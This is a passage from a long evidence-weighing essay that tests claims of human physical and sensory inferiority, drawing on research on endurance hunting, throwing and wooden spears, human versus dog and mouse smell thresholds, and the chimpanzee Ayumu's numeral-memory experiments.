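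Searching old texts for a practice can make it look more common than it was, because the search turns up examples but not the societies that never did it. To check for this, Morin and Winterhalder used surveys from the 1930s and 1940s, in which anthropologists from the University of California asked Native American elders about a fixed list of customs. Of the 141 societies that answered about running down game, 114 had done it. Other written sources mention the practice in only 44 societies of the same region, which suggests that travellers often missed it. A weakness of the surveys is that the elders were describing their parents' and grandparents' time.

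*Extensive locomotor versatility across a global sample of hunter–gatherer societies* (Brill, Mirazon-Lahr and Dyble, 2024) used a standard sample of 53 societies. All of them ran. Among those with records of running to get food, 35% practised endurance pursuit, after a correction for how closely the societies were related. They lived in climates with average annual temperatures from 25°C down to −16°C. The 35% is well below the 81% in the Californian surveys, which may partly reflect gaps in the records, but it is a useful check because those surveys covered only one part of the world.

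Neither method corrects for selective records. A traveller was more likely to record a deer run to exhaustion than a hunter who came home with nothing, and Morin and Winterhalder warn that such reporting could bias their estimates of hunting returns. Recent evidence is also scarce. Winterhalder told UC Davis that there are probably fewer than a dozen examples among contemporary hunter-gatherers, and about 86% of the descriptions date from before 1950. He and Morin suggest that horses, dogs, repeating rifles and falling numbers of game made this way of hunting obsolete. That is plausible, but it has left scientists few chances to measure a real hunt.

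It is even harder to say what early humans did. All the accounts describe modern people from the past five centuries, who had language and, in many cases, equipment. Long legs, a large Achilles tendon, an arched foot and other features that help with distance running appeared at least 1.8 million years ago. Hunting could have favoured these features, but long walks in search of food, or races to reach a carcass before other scavengers, could have favoured some of them too. The accounts therefore show that people can hunt by exhausting prey, but they don't show that human legs and skin evolved for it.

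### The throwing arm

A hunter who catches up with an animal still has to kill it, preferably by throwing something from beyond the reach of its horns. Chimpanzees throw very badly despite their strength. According to Harvard University's *The Evolution of Throwing* (2013), a trained adult male chimpanzee throws a ball at about 20 mph, while professional baseball pitchers exceed 90 mph and players aged 12 or 13 routinely reach 60 to 70 mph. A ball's energy rises with the square of its speed, so a child's 65 mph throw carries about ten times as much energy as the chimpanzee's.

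*Elastic energy storage in the shoulder and the evolution of high-speed throwing* (Roach, Venkadesan and colleagues, 2013) examines where this speed comes from. The researchers attached reflective markers to 20 trained male throwers and filmed them with infrared cameras as they threw baseballs at a target 10 metres away.

A throw begins with a long step and a fast twist of the torso. The bent arm lags behind, and its inertia rotates the upper arm backwards, on average 57° further than the throwers could turn it with their muscles alone. This stretches the tendons, ligaments and muscles around the shoulder like the rubber of a slingshot. As the elbow begins to straighten, the stretched tissue recoils and spins the upper arm forward, in the fastest movement a human body can make.

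The shoulder absorbed an average of 201 joules during the stretch, and the forward rotation then did 346 joules of work. If the tissue returned 90% of the absorbed energy, as Roach and colleagues assumed, recoil supplied about 54% of the rotation's work.

The team also fitted the throwers with shoulder braces that limited how far back the arm could turn. They threw 8% slower, so the ball carried about 15% less energy. This supports the slingshot explanation, but the effect is far too small to explain the whole gap between humans and chimpanzees. The braces only roughly halved the extra rotation, and they left the rest of the human body unchanged.

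Roach and colleagues identified three features that people have and chimpanzees lack. A tall, flexible waist lets the torso turn separately from the hips. The upper arm bone has less twist along its length, so the arm can rotate further back. The shoulder joint faces sideways rather than upwards, which lines up the chest muscle with the turning torso. The waist and the arm bone changed in earlier species, probably for reasons connected with walking upright. All three features first appear together about 2 million years ago in *Homo erectus*, an extinct human species with a body much like ours.

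How well *Homo erectus* could throw is uncertain. *Early Pleistocene faunivorous hominins were not kleptoparasitic* (2021), a paper arguing that early meat-eating humans did not depend on stealing other predators' kills, notes that *H. erectus* had even less twist in the upper arm than modern humans do. Less twist helps modern throwers, but its effect in *H. erectus* is unknown, and the low figure comes partly from the skeleton of a youth, whose arm bone might have changed by adulthood.

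### What a wooden spear could do

The oldest known spear is a broken yew point about 400,000 years old from Clacton-on-Sea in England. Archaeologists have also found at least ten ancient wooden spears at Schöningen in Germany. Many researchers thought such heavy spears were useful only for stabbing, or for throws of 5 to 10 metres.

Milks, Parker and Pope (2019), in *External ballistics of Pleistocene hand-thrown spears*, tested this by giving two replicas of a Schöningen spear, weighing 760 and 800 grams, to six men trained in the javelin. The men made 120 throws, most at a hay bale about the size of the vulnerable area on a large hoofed animal and the rest for maximum distance.

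| Distance to the bale | Hits | Throws | Share that hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 7 | 12 | 58% |
| 10 m | 9 | 36 | 25% |
| 15 m | 6 | 24 | 25% |
| 20 m | 3 | 18 | 17% |
| 25 m | 0 | 18 | 0% |

Aimed spears arrived at an average of 16.6 metres per second with about 108 joules of energy, which is more energy than arrows or darts from a spearthrower deliver, because the spears are much heavier. Milks and colleagues concluded that skilled throwers could use these spears at 15 to 20 metres, and they cite reports of Tasmanians and Tiwi people in Australia throwing accurately at up to 50 metres.

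The athletes had trained for distance rather than accuracy, so experienced hunters would probably have done better. At 15 metres the athletes hit the bale 25% of the time, compared with 13.6% for untrained people in an earlier experiment. But a tailwind helped the spears, the bale stood still, and any touch counted as a hit. Milks and colleagues did not test whether the spears would have pierced hide or killed an animal.

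The speeds also show why throwing did not replace endurance pursuit. A spear thrown at 16.6 metres per second is faster than any human runner but slower than a gazelle at full speed. It takes almost a second to cover 15 metres, and an alert animal can move far in that time. Spear hunters therefore needed prey that was unaware of them, trapped or too tired to run.

### How anatomy and tools may have evolved together

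In *The Descent of Man*, Charles Darwin suggested that walking upright freed the arms and so made humans good at throwing. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) reviews a more recent idea, that bodies and tools changed each other. (Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees.) When a group comes to depend on a tool or a learned skill, people whose bodies suit it have more surviving children. Later generations are better at it, so they use it more and improve it, which favours bodies that suit it still better.

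In Key's account of how the shoulder evolved, hominins first threw stones and sticks to drive off predators or protect a carcass, and those with better shoulders did so more successfully. Their descendants could then try throwing to hunt, for instance to separate a large animal from its young, and might have begun to shape sticks into spears. Learned hunting methods such as endurance pursuit could similarly have favoured better lungs, and *Homo erectus* did have a wider, deeper rib cage than earlier species. Legs may also have changed, partly because hominins who walked efficiently could carry heavy stone tools further.

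Key says that the throwing account is conjecture and that the breathing account still needs data. One difficulty with the throwing account is that *Homo erectus* had a nearly modern shoulder more than a million years before the oldest surviving spear. Wood rots, so Key thinks it reasonable to infer that the first spears were much older than any archaeologists have found, but archaeologists would also find no older spears if nobody had made any.

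The order of events is often unclear too. A small projection on a palm bone, which steadies the hand when it grips a large stone tool, appears in a *Homo erectus* fossil 1.42 million years old. Large hand-axes are older, at about 1.75 million years. The projection may have made the hand-axes possible, or using them may have favoured its evolution.

The brain evolved as part of the same process. Hominins were making stone tools 3.3 million years ago, well before they had large brains. *Homo erectus* had legs like ours by about 1.8 million years ago, but brains of a modern shape appeared only within roughly the last 800,000 years. Roach's team proposes that better throwing brought in more meat, which helped feed larger brains. According to Key, researchers still dispute whether hominins of that time ate more meat overall.

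### Were human bodies really inferior?

This evidence partly supports the factual reply that humans are less physically inferior than the argument claims. People are poor sprinters but among the best animals at running for hours in the heat, and they are the only animals that throw both fast and accurately. Both abilities depend on sweat glands, joints and tendons, which intelligence alone cannot provide.

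Planning a hunt also depended on being able to throw well. Suppose a hunter as intelligent as a modern person could throw no faster than a chimpanzee. At 20 mph, a Schöningen spear would carry about 31 joules, less than a third of the energy the javelin athletes achieved. The hunter could still set an ambush or stab with the spear, but would have to get much closer to a dangerous animal. A weak arm would have been a bottleneck for this kind of hunting, and human arms were good enough to avoid it.

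But these small physical advantages would have been little use without intelligence. Halsey and Bryce, whose race data provide some of the best evidence for human endurance in the heat, doubt that endurance alone explains successful hunts, since many prey animals are faster than people. They think intelligence may explain more. A hunter who cannot read tracks or guess where an antelope will go loses it after its first sprint, however well his body sheds heat.

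Bows and spearthrowers probably took less strength and training to use than heavy spears, and people largely gave up endurance pursuit once they had horses and rifles. Stamina and a good throwing arm may have been necessary when humans first began to hunt large animals, but they explain little of humans' power over those animals now, since someone who can neither run nor throw can still shoot a gazelle.

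## Senses: the human nose against dogs and mice

In laboratory tests, people can detect some odours at lower concentrations than dogs or mice can, although they are far worse at following a trail. Smell is therefore a less clear example of human inferiority than popular articles suggest, which often put a dog's nose at 10,000 to 100,000 times as sensitive as a person's.

### How the human nose got its reputation

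*Poor human olfaction is a 19th-century myth* (McGann, 2017) traces the belief that people have a poor sense of smell to Paul Broca, a French brain anatomist. Broca thought that human intelligence came from the brain's large frontal lobes rather than from a soul. He noticed that the *olfactory bulb*, which receives signals from the nose, is small relative to the rest of the human brain, and that smells don't compel people to act the way they seem to compel other mammals. He therefore classed humans as non-smellers in 1879, without testing anyone's sense of smell.

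Broca's label was mainly about free will. In 1890 Sir William Turner turned it into a claim about ability by replacing it with "microsmatic", a word for animals with feeble organs of smell. *Olfaction in the Multisensory Processing of Faces* quotes Charles Darwin's similar view that smell was "of extremely slight service, if any" to people.

The anatomy is weaker evidence of a poor human sense of smell than Broca thought. The olfactory bulb makes up about 0.01% of a human brain and 2% of a mouse's, but the human bulb is much larger, at about 60 cubic millimetres compared with 3 to 10 for the mouse's. The number of nerve cells in the bulb varies surprisingly little between mammals. In McGann's collected counts, men have slightly fewer than mice, and women have more than mice but fewer than rats.

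Mice have about 1,100 working genes for odour receptors and people have about 390, but the human olfactory bulb has more processing units for each type of receptor, roughly 16 against 2. None of these figures measures how well an animal can smell. Matthias Laska, a zoologist at Linköping University in Sweden, objects in *Human and Animal Olfactory Capabilities Compared* that the low opinion of human smell rests mainly on anatomy and genetics rather than on behaviour.

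### How to test a nose

The usual behavioural measure is the *detection threshold*, the lowest concentration of a smell that a subject can distinguish from no smell. A lower threshold means a more sensitive nose. Researchers often give thresholds in parts per million (ppm) of air, or as the logarithm of that number. Each whole step on the log scale is a factor of ten, so −6 means one part per trillion and −7 means a tenth of that.

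Sarrafchi, Odhammer and colleagues (2013), in *Olfactory Sensitivity for Six Predator Odorants in CD-1 Mice, Human Subjects*, tested six mice, four spider monkeys and twelve people on the same six chemicals. A thirsty mouse put its snout into a port and received two seconds of either the odour or solvent vapour. If it licked a tube when the odour was present, it got a drop of water. After every 40 trials, the researchers diluted the odour tenfold and repeated the test, until the mouse could no longer tell the odour from the solvent.

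The people sniffed three bottles, only one of which contained the odour, and had to pick the right one twice in a row. They started with very weak concentrations and moved up. Someone who smells nothing has a one in nine chance of passing each step by luck, so this method may slightly overstate people's sensitivity.

All six chemicals come from animals that eat mice, such as foxes, stoats and cats, so the team predicted that the mice would be the most sensitive. The mice did better than people on four, but people did better on the other two, including a component of cat urine that every person detected at a lower concentration than any of the mice or monkeys. McGann puts the human advantage for that chemical at about a thousandfold, which is far too large to be due to lucky guesses.

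Laska, who also worked on that study, later compared published thresholds for humans and other mammals, covering 17 species and 138 odours. *Stepping in It* (2015), a post on the smell blog FirstNerve, quotes the results from his conference talk. Humans did better than rats on 31 of the 41 odours tested on both species, and better than dogs on 5 of 15.

Dogs were still ahead on ten of the fifteen. Laska told Smithsonian magazine that he did not mean to imply that people generally have as good a sense of smell as dogs (*In Some Ways, Your Sense of Smell Is Actually Better*). The five odours on which people won come from fruit or flowers, which matter little to a carnivore. Nine of the other ten are acids found in the body odours of animals that dogs might hunt. Fifteen odours is also a tiny sample, and a different fifteen could give a different score.

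### The banana test

The claim that dogs are 10,000 to 100,000 times as sensitive to smells as people comes from studies of one chemical, amyl acetate, which smells of bananas. In 2003, James Walker of Florida State University and his colleagues measured the lowest concentration that people could detect. In 2006, they tested two dogs, a Rottweiler and a Standard Schnauzer, and reported that the dogs' thresholds were lower by that factor. The comparison used only the team's own measurements, but journalists applied it to smell in general.

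Other studies of amyl acetate report very different results. The table combines figures from FirstNerve, Wackermannová, Pinc and Jebavý's review *Olfactory Sensitivity in Mammalian Species*, and Concha, Guest and colleagues' *Canine Olfactory Thresholds to Amyl Acetate in a Biomedical Detection Scenario* (2019).

| Subjects | Threshold (parts per trillion) | Log ppm |
|---|---|---|
| People, lowest result on record | 0.1 | −7.02 |
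| Walker's two dogs | 1.14 and 1.9 | −5.94 and −5.72 |
| People, average of several methods in a 2008 study | 110 | −3.96 |
| Six beagles in a 1984 study | 52 to 32,600 | −4.28 to −1.49 |
| Ten medical detection dogs (odour measured in liquid) | 1.5 to 40,000 | −5.82 to −1.40 |

The lowest human threshold for amyl acetate is 1.08 log units below the lowest for dogs, so the best human result is about 12 times as sensitive as the best dog's. FirstNerve concludes that people are more sensitive to amyl acetate than dogs are. But Walker's better dog is almost 100 times as sensitive as the human average from 2008.

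Comparing record lows favours the species that scientists have tested most. The best of a thousand noses will usually beat the best of ten, even if the two species are equally good on average. Wackermannová and colleagues note that studies of humans tend to have many subjects, whereas studies of dogs tend to have few. The record still refutes the claim that dogs are always 10,000 times better, but it doesn't show that the average person can smell bananas better than the average dog.

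The dogs also varied widely in sensitivity. Concha and colleagues trained their ten dogs in the same way for 30 weeks to sit in front of the one sample in eight that contained amyl acetate. The handler did not know where it was. Despite the same training, the most sensitive dog could detect a concentration about 27,000 times lower than the least sensitive one could, a difference as large as the supposed gap between dogs and people.

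### Mice that smelled almost nothing

In *The effect of odor enrichment on olfactory acuity*, Blount, Coppola and Schaefer (2020) reject the revised view that human smell is comparable to that of rodents. They tested mice on carvone and on limonene, a citrus-scented chemical. The typical mouse detected limonene at 6.16 × 10⁻¹⁷ ppm, more than 15 orders of magnitude below published human thresholds.

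Blount and colleagues attribute this mostly to practice. Each time they weakened the odour, the mice fell back to guessing and had to learn the task again. Other laboratories often stopped after 100 trials, but these mice had up to 340 at each concentration. They calculate that with only 100 trials and an easier pass mark, one group's thresholds would have been about 13 orders of magnitude higher. If they are right, earlier studies made mice look no better than people because the mice were undertrained.

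The limonene figure, however, is hard to believe. One ppm is about 2.5 × 10¹³ molecules per cubic centimetre of air, according to the conversions in Sarrafchi's study, so the reported threshold is about 0.0015 molecules per cubic centimetre, or 1.5 per litre. A mouse breathes in much less than a millilitre at a time. Even if it drew in 5 millilitres during a two-second test, fewer than one test in a hundred would deliver a single molecule of limonene, yet the mice had to be right 85% of the time.

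Either the air contained much more limonene than the team calculated or the mice used some other clue. When Blount and colleagues checked for other clues by putting plain oil in both channels, the mice they tested dropped to about chance. The calculated concentration is therefore more likely to be wrong, perhaps because traces of limonene carried over from one dilution to the next. The team did not measure the vapour directly and acknowledge that such estimates are difficult. The 13 orders of magnitude they attribute to practice depend on the same dilutions, so that figure is doubtful too, although practice surely matters. The carvone result, at about 110,000 molecules per cubic centimetre, is at least physically possible.

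*Scent Detection Threshold of Trained Dogs* has a similar problem. It gives detection limits for eucalyptus water of between one part in 10¹⁷ and one in 10²¹. A millilitre of water contains about 3 × 10²² molecules, so a millilitre of the weakest sample would contain only about 30 molecules of the original eucalyptus water, and nearly all of those would themselves be water.

Other mouse studies did not find a gap anywhere near as large as Blount's. In *The behavioral sensitivity of mice to acyclic, monocyclic, and bicyclic monoterpenes*, the mice's estimated threshold for limonene was lower than most, but not all, published human thresholds, and people seemed more sensitive to lemon-scented citral. *Olfactory sensitivity for mold-associated odorants in CD-1 mice and spider monkeys* (Peixoto, Hernandez Salazar and Laska, 2018) compared mice with published human results for eight mould odours.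 The ranges overlapped for all eight, and for six of them the lowest human average was below the best individual mouse's threshold. People and mice are probably much closer in their sensitivity to single chemicals than either Broca or Blount suggests.

### Why laboratories disagree

Measured smell thresholds depend on the test as well as on the animal's sense of smell. Some laboratories set the threshold at 60% correct answers and others at 85%. Some report the concentration of odour in the liquid and others the concentration in the air above it, and the two can differ greatly. Blount reported a limonene threshold for mice more than 13 orders of magnitude below an earlier one, even though both were measured with the same type of mouse and the same commercial machine.

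Motivation also affects test results, as it did when Finch's chimpanzees pulled ropes for food. Very thirsty mice sometimes licked on every trial, while others paused for minutes between trials. The 1984 beagles worked for water under threat of electric shocks, whereas Walker's dogs searched freely for rewards. Walker's team thought this difference largely explained why their dogs did so much better.

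Wackermannová and colleagues call the results of dog studies "essentially incomparable". Earlier comparisons of dogs with people ranged from finding no difference, in 1954 and 1962, to finding dogs a hundred million times more sensitive to two acids, in 1953. Studies such as Sarrafchi's, which test several species in parallel on the same odours, deserve more weight than comparisons of the lowest thresholds reported for each species, even though people and mice still can't take exactly the same test.

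### Following a trail

A tracking dog needs more than sensitivity to one chemical. It must also pick out one person's scent among many, notice small changes in strength, and keep its nose where the scent is. According to Horowitz et al. (2013), trained dogs can tell which way a person walked from only five footsteps, using the difference in odour between the first and the fifth. *Canine Olfaction* describes three phases of tracking: the dog searches for the track, spends longer deciding on its direction, and then follows it.

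People can also track by scent, but slowly. In 2007 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, laid a 10-metre trail of chocolate scent across a grass field and asked 32 blindfolded volunteers to follow it. Two-thirds succeeded, and people improved with practice. But *Why human olfaction should not be modeled on theories and tasks* points out that each volunteer had three attempts and 10 minutes to finish. Someone who could see the trail would need about 5 seconds. In 10 minutes, an animal walking at 4 km/h would cover more than 600 metres.

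Some of this difference comes from behaviour and body shape. Alexandra Horowitz, who studies dogs at Barnard College, told Smithsonian magazine that "dogs bother to sniff at all". A dog's nose is also near the ground, and its snout delivers a steadier stream of scent. A person might therefore detect the smell of banana in a bottle as well as a dog can and still be useless at finding a lost child by scent.

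### Sight, hearing and missing senses

Humans see well compared with most mammals. A person can make out detail several times finer than a dog or cat can, and roughly a hundred times finer than a mouse can, though eagles can see detail about twice as fine as people can. *The Human Sense of Smell* (Shepherd, 2004) describes a gradual rise of vision and decline of smell in human evolution, as the snout shrank, the eyes moved to the front of the face, and upright posture lifted the nose away from the ground. If so, comparing humans with other animals on smell but not sight leaves out a human advantage, just as comparing them on strength but not endurance does.

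Many mammals hear higher pitches than people do. A young person hears tones from about 20 to 20,000 hertz (vibrations per second). Dogs hear up to about 45,000 hertz, mice to more than 80,000, and some bats and dolphins to more than 100,000. But mice hear poorly below about 2,000 hertz, a range that includes the basic pitch of human voices.

Humans lack some senses altogether. Sharks detect the weak electric fields of their prey, pit vipers sense the heat of warm bodies, and many migrating birds navigate by the Earth's magnetic field. Many mammals also have a second smell system, which detects chemicals in liquids that hardly evaporate. Adult humans have only remnants of its main organ, and Wackermannová and colleagues report no evidence that these contain working nerve cells connected to the brain.

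### Borrowed noses

People compensate for weak or missing senses by training animals and building instruments. According to *Development of an automated human scent olfactometer*, the earliest documented search dogs belonged to 17th-century monks at the St Bernard Pass in the Alps, who used them to find lost travellers. Modern trailing dogs first sniff something that belongs to the missing person. Other dogs find explosives, drugs and some cancers. People have also bred dogs for scent work, though a breed's reputation can mislead. In one test that Wackermannová and colleagues describe, pugs detected weak odours better than German shepherds.

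Instruments can replace some senses completely. A compass detects the Earth's magnetic field, a thermal camera shows body heat, and a telescope lets a person see farther than an eagle. For smell, gas chromatography separates the chemicals in a sample and measures each one. *On human olfactory sensitivity across odorants and across subjects* used it to check how much odour volunteers received. Even so, Concha and colleagues wrote in 2019 that dogs were generally thought to be better than the available man-made sensors, so people still relied partly on another species for smell.

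It is unclear whether a borrowed ability, such as a dog's sense of smell, should count as the borrower's own. It arguably should, because dominance concerns results, and a fugitive gains nothing from a police officer's poor nose if the officer has brought a bloodhound. But the nose is still the dog's, and if we credit people with it as well as with the planning that let them train the dog, we may be counting the same achievement twice. Dogs also borrow from people, since a pet dog benefits from human medicine and farming without understanding either.

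Control is a better test than ownership of whether an ability counts as part of a species' power. The handler chooses which scent the dog looks for, when it works and what happens to the person it finds, so the dog's nose counts as part of human power. The dog has no such control over human medicine, so a vet's skill doesn't count as part of canine power. Control can also be partial. A dog may be tired, distracted or wrong, and its handler can't smell the trail to check. According to *The Role of Olfaction in Dogs*, many legal systems accept a tracking dog's work as supporting evidence but not as sufficient on its own.

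The argument that humans dominate despite being inferior depends on whether borrowed abilities count. If they do, humans have excellent senses, and their dominance is no longer an example of succeeding despite weak ones. If they don't, humans are clearly inferior at tracking by scent and hearing high tones, and they overcame both weaknesses with other abilities. Either way of counting is reasonable if the comparison uses it throughout. Leaving borrowed abilities out is more informative for explaining how humans came to dominate, because it separates the original weakness from whatever made up for it.

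## Memory: the chimpanzee Ayumu and the vanishing numerals

In 2007, researchers in Japan reported that a young chimpanzee named Ayumu had beaten nine university students at remembering where numerals had appeared on a screen. This is probably the main evidence behind Russell's remark that chimpanzees have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. Unlike strength, speed or smell, this would be a mental advantage. However, people who practised the task later matched Ayumu's score, and two students exceeded it.

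### How the test worked

Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007), in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, studied three mother-and-offspring pairs of chimpanzees at Kyoto University. One mother, Ai, was the first chimpanzee to label sets of objects with Arabic numerals, and Ayumu is her son. In 2004, when the young chimpanzees were four, the researchers began teaching the pairs to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in ascending order on a screen.

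About a year later, the chimpanzees moved on to the *masking task*. As soon as a chimpanzee touched the lowest numeral, white squares covered the others, and the chimpanzee had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals underneath. It could look as long as it liked before the first touch. The young chimpanzees generally did better than their mothers, and Ayumu did best.

To compare chimpanzees with people, Inoue and Matsuzawa designed a version with a fixed viewing time, the *limited-hold task*:

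1. The subject touches a white circle to start.
2. Five different numerals, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, appear at scattered places on the screen.
3. After 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds, white squares cover all five.
4. The subject touches the squares in ascending order of the hidden numerals, and any mistake fails the trial.

Five squares have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, so a random guess is right about once in 120 trials. When the numerals stay visible for 210 milliseconds, about a fifth of a second, people don't have time to move their eyes around the screen.

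The students and Ai did worse as the viewing time fell, and Ai scored below the students' average. Ayumu's accuracy hardly changed. At 210 milliseconds he got about 79% of trials right, and none of the nine students came near that. He did significantly better than the students, in the statistical sense, at the two shorter viewing times.

### The missing practice

Ayumu had been touching numerals in order since he was four and had practised a masking task very similar to the final test, while the students had no practice. He then did ten sessions of 50 trials, and each student did one. The earlier training probably mattered more than the extra sessions, because his accuracy was steady across the three viewing times from the first session.

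The choice of subjects also favoured the chimpanzees. Inoue and Matsuzawa picked Ayumu because he was the best of the three young chimpanzees, and compared him with a group of students rather than with the best student from a larger group. The 2007 Live Science news article *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans* reports that all three young chimpanzees' scores stayed steady as display times fell to 210 milliseconds, but the only chimpanzees in the published comparison are Ayumu and his mother.

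Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, gave two people practice on the five-numeral task, and their accuracy rose to match Ayumu's. In 2010, Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson trained two university students, who surpassed him. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, give the students' score as 90% and Ayumu's as 80%.

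Four people are a tiny sample and don't show what the average person could learn, but their results refute the claim that Ayumu's score at five numerals is beyond human ability.

The correction spread more slowly than the original claim. Cook and Wilson complained in a letter to *Science* that popular and scientific media had repeated the claim "widely and uncritically". Collins (2024) quotes their letter in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, where he corrects his own 2012 blog post, which had said the chimpanzees won. Russell's article still credited chimpanzees with the better memory nine years after the letter.

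### Eight and nine numerals

Ayumu may still be ahead of people when there are more numerals. For *The Chimp Challenge*, Roberts and Quillinan put a version of the task online as a game and recorded about 16,500 trials by some 170 players in a month. As a group, the players did slightly better than the original students but clearly worse than Ayumu. But 66 of the better players came within 5% of his score on five numerals shown for 210 milliseconds or less.

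Roberts and Quillinan chose these 66 because they had done well, which is fair to the extent that Inoue and Matsuzawa had chosen Ayumu for the same reason. But the game was also easier than the original. When it showed five numerals, they were always 1 to 5, whereas the chimpanzees saw random selections with gaps in the sequence.

Few players could manage nine numerals. At 210 milliseconds, 75 of 2,347 attempts succeeded (3%), and the best player at that level got 18% right. Matsuzawa has reported that Ayumu gets about 80% right with eight numerals at the same speed. On the masking task with nine numerals, Ayumu scored above 80% after looking for an average of 670 milliseconds, according to *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (Martin, Bhui and colleagues, 2014), which Matsuzawa co-authored.

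Matsuzawa (2021), in *Primate Memory*, says that people typically need 10 to 20 seconds to memorise nine numerals. He accepts that practice improves their scores but, citing a video as his evidence, says that no human has matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy on the nine-numeral masking task.

He may be right, but this comparison has the same weakness as the original. Ayumu had trained for years, while half of the online players completed 24 trials or fewer. In Roberts and Quillinan's analysis, an extra thousand trials of practice was associated with an increase of about 11 percentage points in the share of numerals correct. Part of this may be because good players keep playing, but it suggests that trained people could do much better than 3%. A fair test would give people Ayumu's amount of training with nine numerals.

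It would also need more chimpanzees. Matsuzawa told EarthSky that the young chimpanzees had "no problem at all" with up to eight numerals, but the detailed scores that others cite are Ayumu's, and he could be an unusual animal. According to Science News Explores' *Chimp's gift for numbers*, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey has suggested that Ayumu sees numerals as colours, as some people do, and that a coloured glow stays in place after each numeral disappears. Nobody has confirmed this, but if it is true, Ayumu's score is weak evidence about other chimpanzees.

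### Does the task measure working memory?

*Working memory* is the small amount of information a mind can hold and use over a few seconds, such as a phone number while dialling it. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its size in adults at seven items, plus or minus two. Later estimates that exclude tricks such as grouping items are closer to four. For chimpanzees, Read and colleagues put the figure at two, plus or minus one, about the level of a four- or five-year-old child.

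A simple calculation shows that this figure is hard to reconcile with Ayumu's score. Suppose a subject in the five-numeral task remembers where the first few numerals were and guesses the rest.

| Numerals remembered | Chance of completing the trial |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 120 (0.8%) |
| 1 | 1 in 24 (4%) |
| 2 | 1 in 6 (17%) |
| 3 | 1 in 2 (50%) |
| 4 or 5 | 100% |

Someone who remembers four numerals doesn't need to remember the fifth, because only one square is left. A chimpanzee at the top of Read's range, who can hold three items, would have to guess between the last two squares and would score 50%. To score 79%, Ayumu had to remember four on more than half of the trials. Either his working memory is larger than Read and colleagues allow, or he was using something other than working memory.

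Read and colleagues choose the second explanation. Inoue and Matsuzawa themselves compared Ayumu's performance to *eidetic imagery*, the ability to keep seeing a scene in detail after it has gone. Read and colleagues reply that this is not working memory. They also cite a concern that the white squares may not have erased the after-image on the retina.

The students' results support Roberts and Quillinan's doubt about the task. At 210 milliseconds the students scored between 20% and 40%, as if they remembered only two or three numerals. Adults can usually hold more than that when they have time to take it in, so working memory capacity probably wasn't what limited the students. In the online game, players shown nine numerals for 210 milliseconds found the first one about 80% of the time and then lost track of the others. Roberts and Quillinan cite earlier research in which people remembered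 the identity of a briefly shown symbol for about half a second, but its location for only 150 to 300 milliseconds.

An after-image is a less convincing explanation for Ayumu's score. Matsuzawa describes a trial in which a noise outside distracted Ayumu just as the numerals appeared. Ayumu looked back about ten seconds later, when only white squares were left, and still touched them in the right order. The location memory in those human studies does not last nearly that long. But this is a single anecdote, and the experiment did not systematically vary the delay between seeing the numerals and touching the squares. Read and colleagues think such delays are more informative for comparing species, because nearly all animals do well when they can respond at once.

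Read and colleagues also say that Ayumu lost his ability when the numerals stayed on the screen for 650 milliseconds, which would be very strange for any kind of memory. But the 2007 paper reports nearly the same accuracy at all three viewing times, at least for five numerals, so this part of their case is doubtful.

### How much can chimpanzees hold in mind?

The estimate of two items comes from several other kinds of evidence, none of it decisive. In an earlier masking test with five numerals, Ai was right 65% of the time. She had to remember only three of the numerals, because she could see the first as she touched it and the last was the only one left. Read and colleagues calculate that remembering two and guessing between the last two squares would give 50%, and that her result is statistically consistent with this. But they base the calculation on only 20 trials. A chimpanzee whose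 true success rate was 75% would score 65% or lower in about one in five tests of that length.

In another experiment, orangutans and gorillas chose between two sticks for reaching a grape. When they could see everything at once, they preferred the longer stick if only that one could reach the grape, and chose at random if either would do. When the researchers showed them the grape and the sticks one at a time, hiding each stick afterwards, the apes preferred the longer stick even when the shorter one would do. Read and colleagues infer that the apes could remember both sticks only by forgetting how far away the grape was. But a vague memory of the distance would lead to the same choice, since the longer stick is more likely to reach the grape.

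A team led by Christoph Völter reached a more favourable conclusion in 2019. Their chimpanzees took food from closed boxes and had to avoid reopening the ones they had emptied. In an article for The Conversation, *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own*, the team reports that the best performers remembered at least four items and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven.

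When the researchers shuffled the boxes after each choice, so that only their appearance helped, a chimpanzee named Kofi opened an average of 5.67 boxes out of six before making a mistake. Seven-year-old children had averaged 4.0 in a similar study. But Kofi was the only one of nine chimpanzees to reach the six-box level in that version. Read and colleagues object that the researchers compared their best chimpanzees with average children. In their own analysis of that version, Read and colleagues exclude Kofi as an outlier, which makes the average more representative but leaves out what an exceptional chimpanzee can do.

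Chimpanzees usually seem to have much worse working memory than adult humans, though a few individuals do remarkably well. The evidence doesn't support a general chimpanzee advantage.

### Did language displace memory?

To explain why humans might be worse at Ayumu's task, Matsuzawa proposes that the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees had a strong memory for things seen at a glance, and that humans lost it as they gained language. He calls this the *cognitive trade-off hypothesis*. In his example, an animal with a brown back, black legs and a white spot on its forehead crosses a forest path. A chimpanzee quickly takes in and remembers these details, whereas a person says "antelope", which loses most of them but lets other people know what passed.

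Each ability would suit the way of life of the species that has it. Matsuzawa told Live Science that a chimpanzee patrolling its territory needs to see at once how many rivals are in the bush and where they are. One arriving at a fig tree needs to locate the ripe fruit and the high-ranking males, because it cannot safely eat near them. Human ancestors, in his account, depended more on cooperation and on passing knowledge to their young, for which language is more useful than visual memory.

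Some evidence fits the hypothesis. In eye-tracking studies, people look at each thing for longer than chimpanzees do before moving on, perhaps because they are working out what it means. Ai, who had learned symbols for objects and colours, also did worse than Ayumu, who had not had this language training. But she was much older, and Inoue and Matsuzawa found that young chimpanzees generally did better than their mothers on the task. Age also complicates the comparison with people, because the 2007 test compared a young chimpanzee with human adults. Between 2% and 15% of children aged 6 to 10 have good eidetic memory, and it becomes rarer in adulthood.

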